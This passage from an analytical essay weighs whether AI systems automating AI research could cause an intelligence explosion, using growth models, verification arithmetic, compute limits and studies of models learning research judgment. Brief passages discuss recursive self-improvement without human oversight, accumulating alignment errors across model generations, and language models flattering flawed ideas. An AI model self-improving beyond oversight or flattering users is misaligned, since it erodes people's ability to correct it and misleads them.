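Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case in which AI systems do all the research. They average estimates from three areas of AI and get λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, which add up to 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The table compares this with a slower case, with λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2.

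| Doubling of *A* | λ + φ = 1.39 | λ + φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Tenth | 12 days | 15.7 months |
| All ten together | 1.5 years | 7.6 years |

Both columns end with software about a thousand times better. The slower case still compounds in the modest sense that each month adds more than the last in absolute terms, but only the faster one could become an intelligence explosion.

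A λ of 1.40 is strange, since it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress. But the past data mainly determine the ratio *r* = λ/(1 − φ), which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three areas, and for two of them the uncertainty range extends well below 1. They also warn that computing power grew quickly in the same period, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger computers.

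The same formula gives an *r* of about 5 for the chip figures. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress accelerates, as long as each advance expands the workforce enough. This figure is generous because Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment, as well as people, as research effort.

One weakness of the equation is its assumption that enough poor researchers can replace a good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. In his model, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. Each has its own ratio, again with a threshold of 1.

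Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), which is efficiency's recent growth rate of 0.92 a year divided by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff. His central estimate for capability is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he says this figure is not a probability.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length. By that standard, deciding which of two hypotheses to test counts as easy if an expert can decide in five minutes. Kapoor and Narayanan would say that AI can't yet make such choices, however little time they take an expert.

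The equation also leaves out the time it takes to build a better system, so every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to finish building the system before using it for research. Ord calls this time the "generation time" and shows that if it can't shrink below some minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential but can't become infinite at a finite date, whereas in the standard equation it does so whenever λ + φ exceeds 1. The tenth doubling in the faster column takes 12 days, whereas training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, but they don't know how far this could go.

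### Accuracy sets the direction, speed sets the rate

The growth equation has no separate term for verification. It counts only real gains, so the quality of checking affects δ, the productivity of each researcher.

Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes to a system, of which 100 are good. Each good change improves the system by 1%, and each bad one makes it 0.5% worse. They adopt every change that passes their check.

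| | Accurate check | Lax check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good changes that pass | 80% | 80% |
| Share of bad changes that pass | 5% | 30% |
| Good changes adopted | 80 | 80 |
| Bad changes adopted | 45 | 270 |
| Net result, in percentage points | +57.5 | −55 |

The two checks recognise good changes equally well, but bad changes are nine times as common, and the lax check accepts enough of them to outweigh the good ones. If the effects multiply instead of adding up, the system with the stricter check ends up 77% better and the one with the lax check 43% worse.

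If the laboratory goes through 1,000 proposals a month instead of 1,000 a year, the accurate check's gains and the lax check's damage both accumulate twelve times as fast. A laboratory with only the lax check would do better to adopt none of the proposals. Astronomers had roughly the slow but accurate kind of check, which still produces progress.

The rarer good ideas are, the better a check must be at telling good changes from bad ones. Adopting the changes that pass helps on average if the ratio of the check's pass rate for good changes to its pass rate for bad ones is higher than a threshold. That threshold is the number of bad proposals per good one, multiplied by the harm of a bad change relative to the benefit of a good one. In this example it is 9 × 0.5, or 4.5. The accurate check exceeds it with a ratio of 16, but the lax check falls short at 2.7.

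Suppose researchers have used up the easy ideas, and only 10 of the next 1,000 proposals are good. The required ratio rises to 49.5. The same accurate check now lets through 8 good changes and about 50 bad ones, for a net loss of about 17 points. When good ideas become rarer, a check that used to be accurate enough can start to do harm even if its accuracy stays the same. AI systems that produce many more proposals of lower average quality would have the same effect.

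A laboratory can trade speed for accuracy by repeating a check. If it runs the lax check twice and adopts only the changes that pass both times, it adopts 64% of the good changes and 9% of the bad ones. That turns the loss of 55 points into a gain of 23.5. As with a second scientific instrument, this works only if the errors in the two runs are independent.

The arithmetic is different when a developer uses the verdicts to train a model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning with a verifier that makes mistakes. In their analysis, as long as good answers are more likely to pass than bad ones, training improves the model and the verifier's errors only slow the learning down. This holds however rare good answers are, provided that the model sometimes produces one. When they trained a small model to write Python and deliberately added errors to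 the verdicts, its accuracy rose if good answers were still more likely to pass and fell if they were less likely to, as predicted. The lax check, which passes 80% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, would therefore be usable for training, even though it is ruinous for deciding which changes to adopt. This is because training compares answers with one another and averages over many verdicts, while each bad change that a laboratory adopts does its harm in full.

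Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much verifier error a model can tolerate in training. They trained a model on 374 short programming problems and inverted the verifier's verdicts at random. With 20% of the verdicts inverted, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score it reached with correct verdicts. At 30% it lost about 2 points, and at 40% it did much worse. But they drew the errors afresh each time the model saw a problem, so it had no fixed flaw to exploit. They also tried replacing the verifier with another language model, whose mistakes are unlikely to be random. With a large model as judge, the best score fell only from 0.900 to 0.871, but with a small one it fell to 0.704. They ran the training only once with each judge, and the small judge was also less accurate overall, so the comparison can't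 show how much of the drop came from the pattern of its mistakes.

### Building on results before anyone has tested them

Late verification also lets errors accumulate when researchers build one untested result on another. Suppose each result has a 90% chance of being right, and a conclusion depends on a chain of 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Tadepalli cites a similar model of AI agents, in which agents face a constant risk of failure for each hour the task would take a human, so they are less likely to succeed at longer tasks.

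The 12% figure assumes that errors are independent, that the conclusion needs every link, and that nobody corrects errors along the way. If errors are not independent, the chain may be more reliable. In the extreme case where all 20 results are right or wrong together, the chain holds 90% of the time, but when it fails, every result in it is wrong.

Redundancy makes a larger difference. If two independent lines of evidence support each link, and either is enough, a link fails 1% of the time and the whole chain holds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Darwin's case for natural selection had this kind of support. Even a false link doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, since Kepler reached the right orbit with the help of a wrong theory of magnetism.

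Some fields would do far worse than 12% if their findings formed chains. SCORE found a 55% replication rate in the social and behavioural sciences, and at that rate the chance that 20 dependent results are all right is about 1 in 150,000. Any progress in such fields must therefore come from findings that depend less on one another, or from people catching mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think science is slow to catch them. They found that faulty use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and they contrast this with commercial software, where customers notice bugs and companies lose money if they don't fix them.

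Correcting errors later can turn a loss into a gain. If the laboratory with the lax check eventually finds and removes half of its 270 bad changes, its loss of 55 points becomes a gain of 12.5, provided that nothing else depends on the changes it removed.

The work needed to correct an error rises steeply the longer correction is delayed. Suppose researchers need 20 sound results in sequence, and a perfect test shows whether a block of results contains an error but not where it is. Whenever a block fails, they redo all of it.

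| When they test | Results they must produce, on average |
|---|---|
| After every result | 22 |
| After every 5 results | 34 |
| After every 10 results | 57 |
| Only after all 20 | 165 |

Late testing creates so much extra work here mainly because a failure doesn't show which result was wrong, the difficulty Duhem described. If the researchers could locate the errors, they would have to redo only about two of the 20 results on the first pass, even if they didn't test until the end.

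## How quickly AI research can check its ideas

Researchers who test their ideas late have to redo far more work, so it matters how soon AI researchers can test theirs. Some critics of the comparison with human science argue that checking ideas as slowly as astronomers do could never produce the rapid self-improvement that people forecast for AI. Others argue that AI research avoids astronomy's delays altogether, because its experiments take hours or weeks.

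Arithmetic supports the claim that a slow loop rules out fast self-improvement. If each cycle of proposing and checking makes a system 1% better, doubling its quality takes about 70 cycles. That is just over three weeks with eight-hour cycles and no breaks, 16 months with weekly cycles, and about 4,700 years with cycles of 67 years, the time between Copernicus's book and Galileo's first observations of Venus. Astronomers progressed faster than that because many worked at once and could check smaller questions on any clear night. But the objection isn't about speed, so a slow loop doesn't refute it.

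The speed of AI experiments is a more serious problem for the objection. If AI researchers can check most of their ideas easily, their progress is no evidence that research can advance without easy checks. But this gives little support to people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast, because short feedback loops would make it fast. Both sides therefore need to know which questions in AI research can be answered quickly.

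Running many experiments at once doesn't make each one finish sooner. A laboratory that runs a hundred week-long experiments in parallel gets a hundred results a week, but it still needs ten weeks to test ten ideas that each depend on the result of the one before, however many computers it has.

### What sets the length of the loop

A cycle can't be shorter than the time an experiment takes to run. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in a long sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so extra processors shorten a training run only up to a point. But many engineering questions don't need a full training run. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time, when such a problem would normally take two or three days. Each test gave a clear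 result because the job either crashed or kept running.

Computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how large they can be. This limit may seem less important after the figures that Anthropic released in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In the same article, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do. His colleague Sam McCandlish thinks progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology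 site IT之家.

But a company also needs computers to find out which algorithms are better, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research. Suppose a company sets aside 10²⁶ operations for testing ideas. It can run 10,000 experiments of 10²² operations each, but only ten of 10²⁵.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how research labour and computing power limit each other. The formula makes the rate of software progress proportional to *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *R* is the computing power available for experiments. With *R* fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but researchers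 without spare computing power clearly can't find out which of their ideas work.

Small experiments use less computing power, but their results often don't hold for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little, or even do harm, in small models but become valuable in large ones. He illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network works on each piece of text. In his example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested it only at the smaller size might reasonably discard it, and a test at the larger size would take 100,000 times as much computation.

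This also complicates forecasts that use the growth equation, because some apparent algorithmic progress may come from larger training runs. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when the company tests them at this year's scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. As a growth rate, that is about a quarter less progress. He expects the real error to be small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

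Companies can get an earlier result by measuring pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems.

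As a result, models can improve a lot with little change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. Loss can also improve without a matching gain in capabilities. METR estimates that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster than between 2022 and 2025, but progress on measures of its models' capabilities hasn't sped up nearly as much. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

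Some flaws in a model's behaviour are found only when people use it, because they are too rare to appear in tests or appear only in situations that nobody thought to test. If such a flaw takes six months of use to emerge and a company builds a new model every three months, two successors may inherit the flaw before anyone finds it. If the company builds a new model every 12 days, about 15 may inherit it. Speeding up development without finding such flaws faster therefore leaves more work dependent on models that have not been fully checked.

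In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark supposes that a technique for keeping models aligned with human intentions is 99.9% accurate and that its errors accumulate each time a model builds its successor. Accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, which is more likely if new generations arrive faster than people find the errors.

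Companies may also decide to wait. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each laboratory set limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross them only once it can understand and monitor its models better. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thinks loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. With such limits, safety research would be the slowest part of the loop, however fast the other experiments were.

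### Two fast experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's test of how well Claude speeds up training code has one of the shortest feedback loops in AI research. Clark reports results for four models.

| Model | Date | Average speed-up of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

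The figures are for code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, so they don't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. Anthropic also warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. Anthropic's human benchmark covers only four to eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how far a skilled person would get in a month.

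Another Anthropic project, published in April 2026, had agents study whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question that seems much less suited to automatic checking. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

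They could work quickly because the researchers had turned the question into a score. Let *W* be the weak supervisor's performance, *C* the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and *S* the strong model's performance after training under the weak supervisor. The score is the share of the gap between *W* and *C* that the weak supervision recovers, (*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*). If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

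Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many working hours, so the comparison is uneven. Still, a company can buy 800 hours of agents' work far more easily than it can hire ten times as many specialists.

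Anthropic also reports that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". Agents can apparently do open-ended work very well once someone has found a good way to score it. But the score measured only how well a method worked in the experimental setting. Researchers had to run a separate, more expensive test to find out whether it also worked in a large model.

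### Small steps and friction

Anthropic still expects fast progress, mainly because it thinks AI research seldom depends on great insights. Ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June report, says this is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he expects it can improve itself without them, only more slowly. He thinks there is a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

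If most progress consists of such steps, the history of heliocentrism is a poor guide to AI research. But even small steps include parts that AI may not speed up. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of them a hundred times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to less than one, but the other ten stay the same, so by Amdahl's law the whole cycle becomes only about 9 times faster. Making the 90 hours a million times faster would save less than one more hour, whereas halving the other ten would make the cycle about 17 times faster than it was originally.

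Anthropic has already run into this limit. Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and employees have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. The company now has Claude review every proposed change in response. In a retrospective analysis, it found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Reviewing with Claude shortens the slow part of the cycle, but if people stopped reviewing, the company would need another way to catch the other two-thirds.

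The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this kind of friction to prevent an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models now help build their successors and that this will bring at least a year of rapid progress. But recursive self-improvement also requires each round to bring larger gains than the last, without the process losing efficiency. He thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential, for three reasons.

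One is that agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful, as the divergence between OpenAI's loss and its models' capabilities illustrates. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks.

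Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. Someone directing three or four agents gets much more done than someone working alone, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone for 300. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. The remaining obstacle is that leaders must decide who gets scarce computing power. He thinks a company may let agents spend up to a million dollars a day on small optimisations, but is unlikely to give them billions for experiments without human involvement.

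These limits are plausible, but Lambert doesn't measure them, and some could shrink. For example, a model that becomes better at managing other agents would reduce the need for human direction. His historical example is also weak evidence. When he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, many people expected "AutoML", the automatic search for better network designs and settings, to transform AI research, but it never changed his job. Those systems mostly searched among options that people had defined, whereas language models can write new code, and Lambert expects them to do more.

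Lorica reports that METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This counts only slightly against Lambert, because he also expected rapid short-term progress. METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, where he thinks automation works best.

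It is also unclear how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's tentative estimate was about 80%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but the computing power used for experiments is a separate quantity.

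*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025, which may have come from the same kind of training, adopted later. If so, the acceleration is a one-time speedup and isn't evidence of a loop that keeps getting faster.

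### The long wait of neural networks

AI research has had at least one delay about as long as those in older sciences. All the leading models now depend on neural networks, which only a minority of researchers worked on for much of the field's history.

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical analysis of its limits. A simple perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot detect when exactly one of them is 1. It outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To output 1 when only one input is 1, both *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must be above zero, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must be too. To output 0 when the inputs are both 0 or both 1, neither *b* nor *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* can be above zero. These also add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which then cannot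 be above zero, so no values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* meet all four conditions.

A network with an extra layer can solve the problem, but researchers had no generally accepted way to train one, and many lost interest. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train such networks. Yann LeCun and his colleagues soon used it to read handwritten digits, and banks used their networks to process cheques in the 1990s. Many machine-learning researchers still turned to other methods, which were easier to analyse and often worked as well or better on the small datasets of the time.

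Most of them changed their minds after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in a competition to label photographs. The network's five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network had about 60 million adjustable weights, roughly a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known digit reader. They trained it on more than a million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics cards.

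The experiment that settled the matter took days to run, but it came 26 years after the work on backpropagation. Nobody could have run it in 1986, because neither the photographs nor the processors existed. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about 8,000-fold in 26 years. A team of tireless AI researchers using 1986 computers could have tried thousands of small networks a day without finding out what a large one could do. They might have shortened the wait by finding more efficient methods, but it is hard to see how they could have avoided the wait entirely.

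This case supports the objection better than most of the astronomical ones do. Hinton, LeCun and a few others spent decades on an approach that many colleagues thought had little future, and they were right. But they also had encouraging partial results throughout, including the cheque readers, so they weren't relying on judgment alone. Persistence also doesn't always lead to success. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project, which set out to give computers common sense by hand-writing millions of facts and rules. His team was just as persistent, but today's leading AI systems came from a different approach.

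Some more recent ideas proved useful quickly, while others took decades. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, trained their larger version in three and a half days, and beat the best published results on a standard translation test. Robert Jacobs and his colleagues proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, but researchers didn't show how useful they could be in very large language models until 2017. The transformer's early success was in translation, and it took several more years and much larger models to show how general the design was.

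### Knowing what an experiment measures

A fast experiment is of little use if researchers misunderstand its result. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment, argues that even routine science requires conceptual judgment to prevent such mistakes. He wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found published figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. He thinks the shorter figure is the time the chemicals take to leave the gap between two cells. The researchers had assumed that the chemicals leave by being reabsorbed, but he thinks most of them drift away.

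Repeating the two experiments wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each would give the same figure again. Someone who trusted only measurements might conclude that the answer depends on the method and stop investigating. Dayton Miller similarly mistook temperature effects for an ether wind. Repeating such an experiment every minute would only make a laboratory more confident in its error.

One answer to Wentworth is that researchers can often test a conceptual insight once somebody has had it. If an AI system suggested that the chemical drifts away, biologists could design an experiment to find out. A company could then reward the system for insights that survive such tests. Wentworth replies that this leaves out insights the system fails to mention. People can check a flaw that the system points out in a paper, but if it reports that the paper has no flaws, they have nothing in particular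 to check. He has found that language models sometimes respond favorably to his ideas without mentioning a basic confusion in them.

Human reviewers face this difficulty too, so it doesn't show that AI research can't progress. It does limit what fast experiments can replace. Testing a proposed improvement may take an hour, but nobody knows how long it will take someone to notice that the test measures the wrong thing.

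A small 2026 study gives an example from AI and suggests a more hopeful conclusion. A researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment. In the original, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

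Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three succeeded. The number of requirements that the models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but a record of only success or failure would have shown hardly any progress for years and then a sudden leap. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but contained errors such as a missing minus sign, which made the two debaters cooperate. A program with that error still runs and produces results, but it doesn't test debate.

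The researcher concludes that a task can look impossible to check only because the attempts are too poor to grade. This matters for reinforcement learning, which needs some attempts to score better than others. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes 64 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one success is only 6%. If it succeeds once in ten, at least one success is almost certain. Partial credit helps at lower success rates, but only if some attempts meet more of the requirements than others. The earliest models did so badly that even grading with a checklist would have given their attempts similar scores.

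This is one task, with three attempts per model, and the researcher could write the checklist because people had already done the experiment. It therefore shows that models can improve at a task that someone knows how to check. An original idea has no such checklist. In 1986, for example, nobody could have listed what a correct version of the network that won in 2012 must contain.

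## Whether models can learn research judgment from human records

Many scientific ideas took a long time to evaluate, but the outcomes are now on record. Astronomers have measured stellar parallax, chemists have found isotopes, and citation databases show which papers later researchers built on. A model that learned to predict these outcomes from what people knew beforehand might also predict future ones, and a laboratory could then act on its predictions without waiting for the results.

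These verdicts, like Brahe's observations, took a long time to collect. A computer can now check a guess against them almost instantly, but the check may not be accurate.

However, the verdicts that matter most to the objection are scarce. Physicists chose between the ether and relativity only once, and even a generous list of comparable choices would be far too short to train a model on. The outcomes of those choices are also in language models' training data, so asking a model whether to back Copernicus tests its memory more than its judgment. Researchers therefore train models on ordinary decisions, which number in the millions, and try to test them on work that appeared after their training data ended.

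### What the records leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known reason to doubt that written records contain scientific judgment. He wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called what we can't tell tacit knowledge. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, into a curve whose radius depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Hardly any cyclists know the formula for this radius, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought that scientific skill was also partly tacit, and that scientists learn it by working alongside people who have mastered it.

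In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone. Everyone who built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

Machines may still be able to learn tacit knowledge. Neural networks learn from examples without anyone stating the rule, much as children learn to ride a bicycle through practice. Polanyi's argument is therefore stronger against giving a model written rules for good research than against training it on examples of good and bad choices.

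Research judgment is hard to learn from human records because they contain few of the bad choices. Papers mostly report what worked, and seldom mention the approaches researchers dropped or why they dropped them. A model that sees only successes can't learn what distinguishes them from failures. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to make discoveries, warns that even laboratory notebooks, code histories and peer reviews often leave out the alternatives, or give reasons that people supplied afterwards.

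A community's records may still contain knowledge that none of its members could explain. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, point out that individual reviewers agree with one another only slightly more often than chance. Yet they also note that over decades a field sorts its work into journals whose standing is fairly stable. If that sorting reflects real judgment, a model might learn it from thousands of noisy decisions.

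### Learning from citations and journals

The largest experiment of this kind uses citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) formed 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published up to 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same field and about the same date, but one has many more citations. Without this matching, a model could do well just by knowing that older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations.

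They then trained a language model as a judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. They trained it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), checking its predictions against citation counts.

In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for a judge built on a model with 30 billion weights.

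| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Citations in all fields, after training on computer science alone | 69.7% | 76.4% |

The gains also held when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor, so the judge wasn't simply recognising the work of famous groups. But GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, scored 81.6% on the first test with no special training. Models may therefore pick up much of what the judge learned just by becoming more capable.

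The 2025 result is the most relevant to forecasting, but papers from that year had had little time to collect citations, so it mainly measures early attention. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, which nobody can yet count for a recent paper. They acknowledge that some papers are ignored at first and become influential later.

Finally, they used a smaller version of the judge to train a proposer, a model that reads a highly cited paper and suggests follow-up research. The proposer writes several ideas, the judge compares each with all the others, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An idea that beats five of seven others gets a reward of 5/7.

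Three leading language models then compared the larger proposer's ideas with those of the same model before training, and chose the trained version's ideas 81.5% of the time. But the figure was 73.0% when the proposer learned from an ordinary model that had not been trained on citations. Since equally good ideas would win 50% of the time, roughly three-quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and being chosen by other models is weak evidence that they would work.

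Gong, Li and Zhou trained models to predict which of four journal tiers had published an article, instead of predicting citations. They reduced the articles, which came from eight social sciences, to short pitches without methods or results. The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In management research, they also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The best trained model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the experts' majority vote and 31.1% for the average of eleven leading general models. The comparison favours the trained model because it was trained on 4,479 labelled pitches, while the experts had only their experience. Journals also choose papers partly for their methods and results, which the pitches left out. A careful study can get a weak idea into a top journal,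 and an expert who rated that idea low would be marked wrong even though the rating might be a fair judgment of the idea.

What models learn from these records also goes out of date. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, while the same kind of model trained on recent records scored 58.3%. The model trained on older records put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, because the leading journals had since become more selective. It still did better than the experts, so much of what it had learned was useful after five years, though heliocentrism took far longer than that to win general acceptance.

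### Predicting which idea will work

Benchmarks measure how well a method performed, unlike citations and journals, which reflect what researchers valued. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which would win on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from published papers and gave it a tool for finding related research. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data. The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without that training.

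Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is quite uncertain. Picking the best expert on each topic with hindsight raised the experts' score to 60.0%.

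Published comparisons may be easier to judge than real research decisions, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one. A model could therefore score well by guessing which idea is newer. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested it on ideas from 35 unpublished projects that other researchers had already carried out, where it picked the better idea in a pair 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is probably a better guide to how useful the system would be in a laboratory.

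Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained similar results with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. Their model scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%, counting only answers that were right in both orders. But training on language benchmarks gave their model no advantage over GPT-5 on pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

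Several of these experiments support Polanyi's view that people can judge well without being able to explain how. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% when Wen and colleagues trained it on outcomes alone, but 48.0% when they trained it on explanations it had generated itself. In management research, models trained directly on journal tiers scored at least 55%, while one trained to reason before answering scored 40.3%. Explanations aren't always harmful, though. The difference was smaller for Mule and colleagues, whose reasoning models scored up to 72.7%, and the citation judge did well while writing out its reasoning. But if the most accurate judge gives no reasons, a laboratory can't examine its argument and has to rely on the judge's track record, which takes time to build up in a new area.

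### Learning from the steps of a project

Software projects usually keep a dated record of every change to the code. In AI research, this record can show what people tried before arriving at the method in their paper. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for such records among about 15,000 papers from the NeurIPS conferences of 2022 to 2025. Only 599, or 4%, had a code history that was public, long enough and detailed enough to use.

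A language model grouped the code changes into 13,271 research decisions. For example, it might combine a new component, an edited training script and a new chart into the decision to test an alternative design. The researchers kept about 76% of these decisions to the end of the recorded history, replaced 12% and abandoned the rest. The record therefore includes more than 3,000 discarded choices of a kind that finished papers usually omit.
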